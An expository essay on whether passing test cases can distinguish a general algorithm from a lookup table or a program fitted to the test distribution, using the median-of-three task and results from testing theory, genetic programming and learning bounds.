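# Whether test cases can tell a general algorithm from a lookup table or a program fitted to the test distribution

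## General algorithms, lookup tables and programs fitted to the test distribution

People usually judge a computer program by running it on a set of test inputs and counting the correct outputs. Teachers grade programming homework this way, and researchers use the same method to compare systems that write programs automatically, from evolutionary searches to large language models.

Testers nearly always try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a program will have to handle. A program with a perfect score may therefore use a method that works on every input, contain stored answers to the test inputs, or follow a rule that happens to hold for the sort of input the testers chose. The question is how far test results can distinguish these cases, and what other evidence helps when they cannot.

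### One task, three programs

The median of three numbers is the middle one when they are sorted, so the median of 8, 2 and 6 is 6, and the median of 5, 5 and 8 is 5. *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) includes finding the median as one of 29 beginners' exercises for automatic programming systems. Each input is three whole numbers from −100 to 100. Each number can take 201 values, so there are 201³ = 8,120,601 possible inputs. These make up the input space, the set of all inputs on which a program is supposed to work. The specification states what the program should do on every input, which here is to return the median.

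The same exercise was homework in a first-year C programming course at the University of California, Davis. Smith, Barr and colleagues published the students' faulty submissions and the instructor's seven tests in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). Six of the tests are the six orderings of 2, 6 and 8, with answer 6, and the seventh is (9, 9, 9), with answer 9. Each of the following Python programs passes all seven.

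```
def median_sort(a, b, c):
    return sorted([a, b, c])[1]

def median_table(a, b, c):
    answers = {(9, 9, 9): 9, (8, 6, 2): 6, (2, 6, 8): 6, (6, 8, 2): 6,
               (2, 8, 6): 6, (8, 2, 6): 6, (6, 2, 8): 6}
    return answers.get((a, b, c))

def median_strict(a, b, c):
    if a == b == c:            return a
    if b < a < c or c < a < b: return a
    if a < b < c or c < b < a: return b
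    if a < c < b or b < c < a: return c
```

`median_sort` sorts the three numbers and returns the one at position 1, which is the middle one because Python counts positions from 0. It is a general solver, meaning a program that gives the correct output on the whole input space, which here contains 8,120,601 inputs.

`median_table` stores seven inputs with their answers. If the input is one of the seven, it returns the stored answer without ordering anything, and otherwise it returns nothing. It is a lookup program because it stores answers to particular cases instead of computing them. Hard-coding means writing such answers into a program.

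`median_strict` computes its answer by first handling three equal numbers, then checking for each number whether it lies strictly between the other two. A programmer could easily write this by considering three different numbers and three equal ones but forgetting the case where only two are equal. In that case, all four conditions fail and the function ends without an answer. This happens on 120,600 inputs, about 1.5% of the total. Each of them, such as (5, 5, 8), is a counterexample, meaning an input on which a candidate program is wrong.

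Whether 1.5% matters depends on the distribution, which specifies how likely each input is and therefore how often pairs turn up. `median_strict` is a distribution-matched program, meaning that it gives right answers on the cases likely under one distribution (here, one where pairs are rare or absent) and wrong answers on others.

Lookup programs and distribution-matched programs lie on one scale. A one-line program that returns 9 if the first input is 9, and 6 otherwise, also passes the instructor's seven tests. It contains no table, but it does little more than store the two answers that occur in those tests, and it is right on 80,411 inputs, just under 1% of the space. Someone could also widen the entries of `median_table` one at a time, replacing a single input with a range and a small rule for that range, and no particular step would turn storing into computing. Programs along the scale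 differ in how many inputs each piece handles, which is one for an entry in the table and about eight million for the four conditions of `median_strict`.

A table with all 8,120,601 entries would fit both definitions, as a lookup program by its construction and as a general solver by its outputs. No test of outputs could distinguish it from `median_sort`, but checking its size could.

### Test cases and where their answers come from

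A test case is an input paired with its correct output, or with a rule for checking the output. A person can write down the answer for (2, 6, 8). For larger numbers of cases, the answers usually come from a reference program that someone already trusts, so any mistake in that program becomes a mistake in the tests. The Davis course's grading system ran each student's submission and compared its output with that of the instructor's solution.

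A checking rule removes the need for a stored answer. For the median of three numbers, a checker can accept an output m if at least two of the inputs are no larger than m and at least two are no smaller. This saves little work because the median is easy to find. A checking rule saves a great deal of work when the task is to factor a large number into primes, since the checker only has to confirm that the proposed factors are prime and multiply to the original number.

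The choice of inputs can also determine which programs pass every test. Helmuth and Spector recommend mixing hand-chosen edge cases with random ones. For the median problem, they drew 100 cases for the search. About 30 had exactly two equal numbers, whereas a plain random draw would have produced one or two. `median_strict` passes all seven of the instructor's tests but would fail nearly a third of those 100 cases.

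Those 100 are training cases, which are used to search for, select or write the program. Held-out cases, also called hidden tests, are used only to judge the result. Helmuth and Spector recommend 1,000 held-out cases for the median problem, and they count a run as successful only if its program makes no error on either set. The sets are kept separate because a search keeps a program for its high training score, so that score would be high whether or not the program works on other cases. Overfitting is success on the training cases that does not carry over to other cases.

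Smith and colleagues built a second, independent set of tests for the homework by running KLEE on the instructor's solution. KLEE is a tool that analyses a program and constructs inputs to exercise each of its branches. It produced six cases: (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 2, 3). The programs' results differ when the instructor's seven cases are used for training and these six are held out.

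| Program | Training cases passed (of 7) | Held-out cases passed (of 6) | Inputs right (of 8,120,601) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `median_sort` | 7 | 6 | 8,120,601 |
| `median_strict` | 7 | 4 | 8,000,001 |
| 9 if the first input is 9, otherwise 6 | 7 | 0 | 80,411 |
| `median_table` | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The lookup program fails at once, as it would on almost any new cases. `median_strict` fails only because the new set happens to include two inputs with two equal numbers, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). It would have passed all six held-out cases if each had contained three different numbers. Its score of four out of six also understates its accuracy over the whole input space, which is 98.5%, because inputs with two equal numbers are far more common in the six cases than in the full space.

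For some tasks, the cases can cover every possible input. A function with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations. *Runtime Analysis of Cartesian Genetic Programming in Evolving Boolean Functions* (2026), a study of a method that evolves programs in the form of graphs, calls the full list of these combinations and their outputs the complete training set. A program that fits the complete set is correct. But the list has about a thousand rows at ten inputs and over a billion at thirty, so for larger functions researchers train on a sample and estimate the program's error from cases outside it. The median task already requires sampling, and a hundred training cases cover about one in 81,000 of its possible inputs.

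### One generation of genetic programming

Much of the evidence on false success comes from automatically generated programs. Genetic programming generates programs by repeatedly selecting, mutating and recombining them according to fitness, a score computed from the training cases. According to McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, it differs from other evolutionary computation in that it evolves executable programs and determines each one's fitness by running it to see what it does.

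Suppose the search may build expressions from the inputs a, b and c and the operations min and max, which return the smaller and the larger of two numbers. The instructor's seven tests are the training cases. The search begins with a population of random expressions, and three of them are:

```
max(min(a, b), c)
min(max(a, b), c)
b
```

The system runs every program on every case and computes fitness. Most traditional systems, according to Klein and Spector (2008), in *Genetic Programming with Historically Assessed Hardness*, add up the absolute errors:

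F = Σ |e_c|

Here e_c is the difference between the program's output and the correct output on case c. Lower is better, and 0 means that every output matches. The first expression returns 8 in place of 6 on (2, 6, 8) and on (6, 2, 8), so its total is 4. The second returns 2 in place of 6 on (6, 8, 2) and on (8, 6, 2), for a total of 8. The expression b scores 12. (For the median, Helmuth and Spector counted each case only as right or wrong. On that measure the first two expressions tie, with two failures each.)

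The system then selects parents. *Evolutionary Discovery of Sequence Acceleration Methods for Slab Geometry Neutron Transport* (2025), which evolves formulas for a physics calculation, uses tournament selection, a common method in which the system picks a small group of programs at random and the one with the best fitness becomes a parent. Many systems also copy their best programs unchanged into the next generation, so that the best fitness cannot get worse from one generation to the next.

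Recombination, usually called crossover, replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of another. If the system cuts the final c out of the first expression and inserts the whole of the second, the child is

```
max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c))
```

and this is a general solver for the median. Mutation changes a piece at random. Turning the final c of the first expression into b gives max(min(a, b), b), which always equals b, so the fitness worsens from 4 to 12. Parents, children and mutants then make up the next generation, and the cycle repeats until some program reaches zero error or the budget runs out.

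The crossover above is lucky, and a search over only two operations is very small. Helmuth and Spector gave their system 75 instructions for this task and up to 200 generations of 1,000 programs each. At 100 training cases per program, that allows up to 20 million program runs.

The fitness formula does not account for generality. `median_strict`, `median_table` and the general solver all have zero error on the seven cases, so the search would stop and return whichever it found first.

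Genetic programming is one form of program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from examples or from a specification. When a system receives only examples, they serve as the specification. Ke, Stolee and colleagues illustrate this with the median in *Repairing Programs with Semantic Code Search*. Instead of typing keywords, the user supplies input-output pairs such as (2, 6, 8) and 6, and a constraint solver searches a store of existing code for fragments consistent with them. Other methods derive a program directly from the examples. McDermott and O'Reilly contrast genetic programming, which produces mostly faulty programs and tests them, with inductive programming, which typically handles only programs known to be correct. When the only specification is a list of examples, however, "correct" means only that the program is correct on those examples.

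A language model usually gets a written description of the task as well as examples. In a 2026 retrospective on their benchmark in the newsletter of SIGEVO, the Association for Computing Machinery's evolutionary computation group, Helmuth and Spector still consider genetic programming useful for tasks where examples are more natural to give than a description.

### What the score is for

An instructor already knows the medians of the seven test cases, so giving a function full marks for them means expecting it to also work on inputs nobody has tried, such as (−3, 40, 17). That expectation is correct for `median_sort`. It is wrong for `median_table` on every input outside the seven cases, and for `median_strict` it depends on the input. The three programs get the same score but behave differently on new inputs, so it matters how a program passed the tests.

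Some uses don't require a general algorithm. Helmuth and Spector acknowledge that software with known bugs is often useful, and that approximately correct programs can be appropriate for tasks such as fitting a formula to data. They require perfect outputs because the goal of their benchmark is to pass every case. A program's error rate is the probability that it is wrong on a case drawn from a stated distribution. If the inputs in use follow the same distribution as the test cases, the error rate in use is the one the test measured. For example, three thermometers that report many decimal places will almost never agree exactly, so `median_strict` is as good as `median_sort` for taking the median of their readings. Even a lookup program is enough when the possible inputs are few and known, such as the months of the year.

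This seems right to me when its condition holds, but the condition is about future inputs, which can change even if the program and its specification don't. For example, `median_strict` might be given the marks of three judges, each a whole number from 1 to 10. If every mark is equally likely, exactly two of the three are equal 27% of the time, and the program that failed on 1.5% of the input space now fails on more than a quarter of the inputs it receives.

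## What passing a finite set of cases proves

For any set of cases that leaves out at least one input, some wrong program passes all of them. To build one, take a correct program and change its answer on an input outside the set:

```
def median_trap(a, b, c):
    if (a, b, c) == (-3, 40, 17): return 0
    return sorted([a, b, c])[1]
```

`median_trap` is wrong on (−3, 40, 17), whose median is 17, and right on every other input. If a tester adds that case, someone can write another program that fails only on a different untested input. The instructor's seven tests leave out 8,120,594 inputs. Each has 201 possible answers, so 201^8,120,594 different functions pass all seven tests, and only one of them is the median.

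A tester who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell the system under test from any other system that could have produced the same observations. Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020) call this general principle the indistinguishability condition in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*.

Even passing a test on every possible input does not prove that a program will always return the right answer. Suppose a tester runs a program on all 8,120,601 inputs and gets the right median each time. A program with a hidden counter could give the same answers and then return 0 from then on. To rule this out, the tester has to assume that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gets the same output. Testing cannot establish this, but for `median_sort`, reading its one line of code does. The rest of this section assumes determinism.

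Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as Zhu, Hall and May recount in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997). In Torabi Dashti and Basin's restatement, tests can show that a behaviour occurs but never that it does not, even if the tester could run infinitely many. Tests can therefore prove that a program meets some requirements. If a magic 8-ball must be able to answer "ask again later", one such answer proves that it can. But no number of correct outputs can prove that a program returns nothing except the median, although one wrong output can disprove it.

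### Conclusive tests and the alternatives they rule out

In the 1970s, testing theorists looked for a rule for choosing test cases that would make passing them proof that a program is correct. Zhu and colleagues credit Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) with two requirements for such a rule. A program must either pass all the test sets that follow the rule or fail all of them, and at least one of those sets must reveal each error in the program. Passing any one set would then prove the program correct, because an error would make it fail some set and therefore all of them. Howden showed in 1976 that no computable rule meets both requirements.

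In 1982 Budd and Angluin distinguished two senses in which test data can demonstrate that a program is correct, and Bergadano and Gunetti restate both in *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning* (1996). In the first sense, a test set is reliable for a program P if P's agreement with the correct program on that set implies that they agree on every input.

Reliable sets are easy to produce, but it is hard to recognise that a set is reliable. The single case (5, 5, 8) is reliable for `median_strict` because the program fails it, and the empty set is reliable for `median_sort` because the program is correct. However, anyone who could certify the empty set for `median_sort` would already know that the program is correct.

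The second sense applies when nobody has a correct program to compare with. The tester instead lists alternatives to P and assumes that the list contains at least one correct program. A test set is adequate if every alternative that computes a different function from P gives a different output from P on at least one test.

Let P be `median_sort`, and let the alternatives be a correct program and three wrong ones: `median_strict`, `median_table` and the one-liner that returns 9 or 6. The single case (5, 5, 8) is adequate, because P returns 5 while `median_strict` and `median_table` return nothing and the one-liner returns 6. The instructor's seven cases do not separate P from any of the three wrong programs. If `median_trap` is added to the alternatives, a second case, (−3, 40, 17), is also needed. If every possible program is an alternative, only the full list of 8,120,601 inputs is adequate,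 and no finite set is adequate for a task with unlimited inputs.

How much a passed test proves depends on which wrong programs were possible. Bergadano and Gunetti built a test generator on this idea. Their system looks for an alternative to the program under test that is consistent with the cases so far, finds an input on which the two differ, adds that input to the cases, and repeats until no differing alternative is left.

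Weyuker's 1983 definition of adequacy, as Bergadano and Gunetti give it, requires roughly that the test cases contain enough information to reconstruct the program. Someone runs a program P on the test inputs and gives the resulting input-output pairs to a procedure that infers programs from examples. The test set is adequate if the inferred program is equivalent both to P and to the specification.

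Fraser and Walkinshaw (2015), in *Assessing and generating test sets in terms of behavioural adequacy*, show why this requires more than the usual measures do. In their example, five tests execute every branch and path of a short program that sorts people into weight categories by body mass index. The tests still miss an error that classifies some people with an index between 21 and 25 as overweight instead of normal, because none of the tests falls in that range. The five results are not enough to work out the relation between height, weight and category.

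Weyuker's definition leaves the choice of inference procedure open, and that choice can affect whether a set of tests counts as adequate. Given the instructor's seven median cases, a procedure biased toward short programs might well return "9 if the first input is 9, otherwise 6", which would make the tests inadequate. A procedure that can only combine the inputs with min and max would have to return the median, for a reason given below in the discussion of sorting networks.

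Exact inference is also rarely feasible, which Fraser and Walkinshaw give as a main reason the idea stayed theoretical for thirty years. Their tool instead scores a test set by inferring a model from part of it, measuring how well the model predicts the remaining results, and averaging over several such splits. On 18 Java units, test sets with higher scores found more faults than sets built to standard coverage criteria. The score measures only how thoroughly the tests explore what the program does. A model that predicts a faulty program's wrong answers gets a perfect score, so someone still has to check the outputs.

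### Random cases and the error rate

A weaker guarantee needs no list of alternatives, but the cases have to be random. Fix a program first, then draw n cases independently from some distribution. If the program's error rate under that distribution is e, it passes each case with probability 1 − e, so it passes all of them with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

This is never more than exp(−en). To bring it down to a small number d, it is enough to take

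n ≥ ln(1/d) / e

A tester who sees n passes can then state with confidence 1 − d that the error rate is below e. For 95% confidence, ln(1/d) is almost exactly 3, so n passes and no failures put the error rate below about 3/n. *Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) gives the example of 45 failure-free cases for 90% confidence that a program is right at least 95% of the time.

The formula doesn't include the size of the program or of the input space. Hamlet considered this a defect and thought the resulting numbers were much too low. They are correct for what they measure, but an error rate below 5% falls far short of showing that a program is a general solver.

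For the median task, the table gives the chance that each of three faulty programs passes random cases drawn uniformly from the whole input space.

| Program is wrong when | Error rate | Passes 100 cases | Passes 1,000 cases | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exactly two inputs are equal (`median_strict`) | 1.49% | 22% | 3 in ten million | 201 |
| all three inputs are equal | 1 in 40,401 | 99.8% | 97.6% | about 121,000 |
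| the input is (−3, 40, 17) (`median_trap`) | 1 in 8,120,601 | 99.999% | 99.99% | about 24 million |

A thousand random cases are very likely to catch `median_strict` but very unlikely to catch a program that fails only when all three numbers are equal. To be very likely to catch `median_trap`, random testing needs about three times as many cases as there are inputs, because random draws repeat, so running every input once would take fewer cases.

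Random cases often miss a rule that is nearly always right, but they are good at exposing stored answers. Even a lookup table that covers half of the input space, about four million entries, passes 20 fresh random cases only about once in a million tries.

The confidence level describes the test. A program with an error rate of e or more would pass at most a fraction d of the time. This is easily misread as the probability that the program is correct, which also depends on how likely the wrong programs were beforehand. Suppose a program is equally likely to be `median_sort` or `median_strict`. After 100 passes, the probability that it is `median_sort` rises from 50% to 82%. If the alternative is instead the program that fails only on three equal numbers, 1,000 passes raise that probability from 50% to 50.6%.

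Hamlet also disliked having two numbers, a confidence and an error rate, and proposed a single "probability of correctness" that would not depend on how often each input occurs in use. He calculated it using a result about how many random draws it takes to see every kind of object in a collection, with successes and failures as the two kinds. But the result covers only kinds that turn up often enough, which for a 0.99 probability of correctness means on at least one draw in a hundred. It therefore does not cover a program that is wrong on one input in 40,401.

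### The distribution behind the number

A measured error rate applies only to the distribution the test cases were drawn from, so testing `median_strict` on evenly drawn triples does not measure how often it fails on three judges' marks from 1 to 10.

If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the error rate in use is still at most k times the error rate in testing. For the judges' marks, k is about 8,121, since each possible triple of marks has probability 1/1,000 in use and 1/8,120,601 in testing. Guaranteeing 99% accuracy on the judges' marks from this bound, with 95% confidence, takes about 2.4 million passes on cases drawn from the full range. If the cases are drawn from the marks themselves, 300 passes are enough.

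For real software the distribution of use is often unknown, and a uniform distribution over all possible inputs can be a poor substitute. Hamlet's example is a program that processes radar signals. Real signals have a structure that nearly all possible inputs lack, so uniform random tests would almost never include a signal like those the program receives in use. A tester could record live signals instead. Hamlet's more serious objection concerns large programs whose inputs are mostly special cases handled by separate pieces of code. Good results on one piece are then no evidence about another, and tests that seldom run a piece provide little evidence about it.

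Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, distinguish two conflicting purposes of testing. Finding failures calls for unusual inputs, while estimating performance in daily use requires inputs that resemble that use. Helmuth and Spector's training cases, with their extra pairs, are suited to finding failures, so the share of them that `median_strict` fails is not an estimate of its error rate in use.

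### Choosing among many programs

The bound (1 − e)ⁿ holds only if the program was fixed before the cases were drawn. Hamlet points out that a programmer who knows the tests can adjust an incorrect program until it passes them without making it correct. An automatic search that tries many programs and keeps the one that scores best can similarly produce an incorrect program that passes, even if nobody intends it.

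Suppose a search tries 300,000 candidate programs, each wrong on 10% of inputs, and the test cases had no influence on how the search built them. Helmuth and Spector's budget allows 200,000 candidates for the median problem. Each program passes 100 random cases with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so about eight of the 300,000 will pass by luck.

If the search also includes one general solver, stops at the first perfect score, and the candidates' faults are unrelated, it returns a wrong program about seven times in eight. A perfect score is real evidence of correctness when only one program was tested, but here it mostly reflects the number of programs tried.

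The standard correction is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. For N candidates, the chance that any program with error rate e or more passes all n cases is at most

N(1 − e)ⁿ

and keeping this below d takes

n ≥ (ln N + ln(1/d)) / e

To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, a single program must pass 300 cases, while a program selected as the best of 300,000 candidates must pass 1,561. The required number of cases grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates adds only 69 cases.

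An evolutionary search breeds each generation from the programs that did well on these cases, so the candidates depend on the cases. N then has to include every program that the search might have produced under a different draw of cases, not just the ones it ran. With Helmuth and Spector's 75 instructions there are 75⁵⁰ sequences of 50 instructions, and a guarantee covering all of them requires about 22,000 cases. Shorter programs are fewer and need fewer cases, which is one reason program size matters as evidence. The 22,000 figure is for the worst case, and a real search may overfit far less, but one cannot tell from a perfect training score whether it did.

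Testing on held-out cases makes that calculation unnecessary, because the search selects one program before anyone runs it on them. N is therefore 1 again, and the simple bound applies. The chance that any of the eight lucky programs would pass 100 fresh cases is about 1 in 5,000.

### When held-out cases wear out

Held-out cases have that advantage only the first time they are used. If the program fails them and someone adjusts the search and tries again, that person is now using the held-out cases to select a program, just as they used the training cases.

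If a single program passes 1,000 held-out cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 0.3%. This evidence weakens if a developer keeps using the same cases to test new attempts, and how fast it weakens depends on how much the developer learns from each one.

Suppose a developer makes up to ten attempts, learning only whether each one passed every case, and stops at the first success. The developer reaches the third attempt only after two failures, so the feedback before it is always the same, and the third program could have been chosen in advance. The same is true of every attempt, so the union bound applies with N = 10 and puts the error rate of the program that passes below 0.53%. Allowing repeated attempts therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly.

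If the developer sees the score each time, the second program can depend on which of 1,000 possible failing scores the first received, the third on which of a million possible pairs of scores the first two received, and so on. By the tenth attempt, there are about 10²⁷ programs that the developer might have submitted. The guarantee weakens to an error rate below 6.3%, about twenty times worse than for a single use. This is again the worst case, and the guarantee weakens much less if the developer makes changes for reasons unrelated to the scores. If the developer sees the held-out cases and their answers, the guarantee disappears, because the next program can be a table of them.

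Passing a held-out set also gives little evidence about the method that produced the program. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish how well one fitted model performs from how well the learning algorithm performs over many training sets. Held-out data can easily measure the first. For the second, they prove that if the analyst can run the algorithm but not study how it works, no test can have much power unless the available data is many times larger than one training set. So one evolved program that passes its held-out cases supports a claim about that program, but a claim that genetic programming reliably finds the median requires many runs on separately drawn training cases. Those cases are easy to get for the median, because a reference program can label any number of them, but hard to get when people have to write each one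 by hand.

### Sorting networks and the 0-1 principle

All of these difficulties come from allowing any program as an alternative. When something other than the tests restricts which programs are possible, a finite and sometimes very small set of cases can be conclusive.

A sorting network sorts a list with a fixed sequence of comparators. Each comparator takes the numbers in two positions and puts the smaller in the first position and the larger in the second. Five comparators are enough to sort four numbers if they are applied to positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 3.

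The 0-1 principle is that a network of comparators sorts every list if it sorts every list of zeros and ones. If a network sorts some list incorrectly, it outputs a larger number ahead of a smaller one, say 7 ahead of 4. We can then replace every number in the input greater than 4 with 1 and every other number with 0. The replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so each comparator now outputs the replaced versions of the numbers it output before. The network therefore outputs a 1 ahead of a 0, which means it also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

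There are 2ⁿ lists of n zeros and ones. Parberry notes in *On the Computational Complexity of Optimal Sorting Network Verification* that n + 1 of these are already sorted and need no test, which leaves 2ⁿ − n − 1. For four numbers that makes 11 tests, and a network that passes all of them sorts any four numbers, whatever their size. If a designer leaves out the last of the five comparators, the network fails on 0101, 0110, 1001 and 1010 and passes the other seven tests.

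None of the 11 is redundant. Parberry reports that for every unsorted list of zeros and ones, some network sorts all the others and fails on that one. A complete test of a network with 16 inputs therefore needs 65,519 lists. That is far fewer than the 21 trillion orderings of 16 different numbers, but the count roughly doubles with each further input. Parberry also proves that checking whether a network sorts correctly is co-NP-complete, even for fairly shallow networks, so an efficient method for checking all of them is unlikely to exist.

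Random testing is a poor substitute for testing every list of zeros and ones. If a 16-input sorting network fails on only one such list, and that list has eight ones, the network missorts one in 12,870 orderings of 16 distinct values. It then has a 92.5% chance of passing 1,000 random orderings.

The same argument applies to the genetic programming example in the previous section, where the search could build expressions only from a, b, c, min and max. Consider three of the instructor's tests, (2, 6, 8), (8, 2, 6) and (6, 8, 2), each with answer 6. If the 6 and the 8 become ones and the 2 becomes a zero, the answer becomes 1, so the expression returns 1 when two of its inputs are 1. If only the 8 becomes a one and the other two numbers become zeros, the answer becomes 0, so the expression returns 0 when a single input is 1. Together the three tests cover all six lists of length three that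 contain both zeros and ones, and the expression agrees with the median on each.

So any expression in min and max that passes those three tests is a general solver, however long it is, and a perfect score in that example's search would have been reliable. The seven tests that `median_table` passes without computing anything are more than enough for such expressions, because nobody can write `median_table` or `median_strict` using only min and max. Helmuth and Spector's 75 instructions don't restrict programs in this way.

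### Polynomials

A nonzero polynomial in one variable of degree at most d has at most d zeros. Two polynomials of degree at most d that agree at d + 1 points are therefore the same, since their difference would otherwise have more than d zeros. If a program is known to compute a polynomial of degree at most 3, four correct outputs at different inputs prove it correct.

With n variables, a method that only evaluates the polynomial at points fixed in advance may need (d + 1)ⁿ of them, according to Lipton (2009), in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*. Twenty variables and degree 3 give about 1.1 trillion. Random points do far better. The Schwartz-Zippel lemma concerns a polynomial of total degree d that is not identically zero, evaluated at a point whose coordinates someone draws at random from a finite set S. The probability that the result is zero is at most

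d / |S|

where |S| is the number of elements in S. Drawing from a million values, one random point exposes any wrong polynomial of degree 3 with probability at least 99.9997%, whatever the number of variables.

Suppose a program should compute (x + y)(x − y), which equals x² − y², but a sign error makes it compute x² + y². The difference is 2y², which has degree 2. If x and y are chosen independently and uniformly at random from the whole numbers 0 to 99, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma says a test has at most a 2% chance of missing the error. The actual chance is 1%, since the two formulas agree only when y is 0. The chance that three independent tests all miss it is one in a million.

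In the general bound (1 − e)ⁿ, e is not known in advance, and for arbitrary programs it can be as small as one input in eight million. The lemma gives a lower bound on e for polynomials of low degree, because a wrong polynomial differs from the right one almost everywhere on a large enough set. Lipton recounts that he and Richard DeMillo published a slightly weaker version of the lemma in 1978 for software engineers, with program testing as the application.

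### Automata with a bounded number of states

Programs that remember something from one input to the next need a different restriction. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time, and its output depends on the symbol and its current state, which is one of a limited number. Tsun Chow's W-method, from 1978, constructs a complete test for such a machine if the tester can reset it to its starting state and it has no more than a stated number of states.

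Take a machine that reads bits and reports after each one whether the number of ones so far is odd, with output 1 for odd and 0 for even. The correct machine has two states, even and odd. The method needs two ingredients:

- sequences that reach each state and then try each symbol from it, which here are 0 and 1 from the start, and 10 and 11 for the odd state
- a sequence that tells the states apart, which here is a single 1, since the even state answers it with 1 and the odd state with 0

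Joining them gives tests that exercise every transition and then check which state the machine reached. After dropping any test that is the beginning of a longer one, three remain: 01, 101 and 111. The correct outputs are 0, 1 for 01; 1, 1, 0 for 101; and 1, 0, 1 for 111. Any machine with at most two states that produces these outputs handles sequences of any length correctly.

The proof depends on the bound on states. A three-state machine could count correctly up to two ones and then answer 1 to every further 1. It would pass all three tests but fail on 1111. To cover three-state machines, the method inserts each possible symbol before the final check, which gives six tests, including 1111. Each additional state doubles the number of tests, so allowing for 20 extra states takes over three million. If the number of states is unlimited, a machine can always answer correctly up to the length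 of the longest test and fail on a longer input.

### Programs that only move or count

Under some restrictions on the program, one test is enough. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation to Test the Functional Correctness of Programs*, study LISP programs that take a nested list apart and reassemble the pieces, with no conditions and no loops. How such a program rearranges the pieces cannot depend on their values, so a single input in which every element is different shows where each piece goes. They prove that one such input separates any two of these programs that differ, provided the programs do no unnecessary work and give a result on it.

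A finite set of tests can also prove properties of some programs with loops. Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000), in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, extend the rule about d + 1 points from polynomials to functions with certain simple patterns of recursion. One of their examples tests whether a program that reverses a list always returns a list of the same length. They first derive from the code a function that computes the output length from the input length. The form of this function places it in a class where any two different functions give different results on at least one of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the original program preserves the length of four lists, one of each of these lengths, this proves that it preserves the length of every list.

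The four runs prove only that the program preserves the length of its list, which a program that returned the list unchanged would also do. They prove this only because someone has already analysed the code to establish which class it belongs to. The same holds for the networks, polynomials and automata. Outputs alone cannot establish that a program belongs to the restricted class, so this has to come from knowing how the program was built.

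### Why arbitrary programs have no complete test

A general programming language allows the patch that turned `median_sort` into `median_trap`, which added a condition that changes the answer for one input. Polynomials of bounded degree do not allow such a patch, because changing a low-degree polynomial's value at just one of a large number of points produces a function that no low-degree polynomial matches. An automaton needs extra states to recognise one long sequence and treat it differently. A sorting network can fail on only one list of zeros and ones, so a complete test must include every unsorted list of zeros and ones.

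Forbidding obvious patches would not help, because ordinary computation can also produce rare faults. Let P be the program that returns 0 for every whole number n. For any program M, let Q be the program that runs M for n steps and returns 1 if M has finished and 0 otherwise. P and Q agree on every n exactly when M never finishes. Any finite test set has a largest n, and some program M finishes only after more than that many steps. The Q built from that M passes every test but is not equivalent to P.

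Budd and colleagues prove a related limit on finding test sets automatically. Suppose a method could generate, for any program P, a finite set of cases that separates P from every program that computes something different. Running P and any other program on those cases would then decide whether the two are equivalent, because their outputs would match exactly when they are. No algorithm can decide equivalence for most programming languages, so no such method exists for those languages.

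There are only finitely many programs up to any given length, so a test set with at most one case per wrong program can rule out all the wrong ones. But no single procedure can produce such a set for every length, because that procedure could be used to determine which programs finish and which run forever.

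## Program size and running time as evidence

A list of the medians of all 8,120,601 possible inputs takes about 8.1 million bytes at one byte per answer. The source code of `median_sort` takes 57 bytes, which is too few to store a separate answer for each input. Even when nothing else restricts which programs are possible, a tester with access to the code can measure its length without running it, and that length limits how many answers the program can store.

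The limit depends on how much information the answers contain, and the instructor's seven medians, six 6s and a 9, contain very little.

Suppose instead that n cases have yes-or-no answers and that someone chose each answer by flipping a coin. There are 2ⁿ equally likely lists of answers. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^L programs of at most L bits, which is fewer than 2^(L+1), and each gives only one list of answers on the n inputs. The chance that any of them matches all the answers is below

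2^(L+1−n)

A 57-character program is 456 bits long, at 8 bits per character. If 500 yes-or-no answers are chosen at random, the chance that any program that short matches all of them is less than one in eight trillion. So if a program that short does match 500 test answers, the answers almost certainly follow some regularity, and the program computes it.

### The Occam bound

The same count gives a guarantee about new cases. Putting 2^(L+1) candidates into the union bound shows, with confidence 1 − d, that a program of at most L bits has an error rate below e if it passes n random cases, where

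n ≥ ((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / e

With L = 456, e = 1% and d = 5%, the bound requires about 32,000 cases. So if a program of at most 57 characters passes 32,000 random cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. Each additional character adds about 555 cases. With held-out cases, 300 would be enough for the same conclusion, but the Occam bound holds even when the search has already used every case.

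This bound is uninformative for a lookup program. If the program stores one bit for each of n yes-or-no answers, L is at least n, and the bound guarantees only an error rate below roughly one half, about what random guessing achieves.

*Occam's razor* (Blumer and colleagues, 1987) proved that an efficient procedure is a learning algorithm if it always finds a nearly shortest rule consistent with the observations. Under the definition Leslie Valiant gave in 1984, this means it efficiently finds a rule that is probably right on nearly all new cases. The rule can grow with the number of cases, as long as it grows more slowly. With high probability, a program of 100 bits that passes 10,000 cases has an error rate below 0.73%, and one of 1,000 bits that passes a million cases has an error rate below 0.07%.

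A program's length depends on the programming language. `median_sort` is short partly because Python already contains a sorting function. This doesn't weaken the bound, because Python's designers wrote that function before anyone drew the cases. The bound would fail if someone saw the cases and then designed a language in which a single symbol stood for all of `median_table`.

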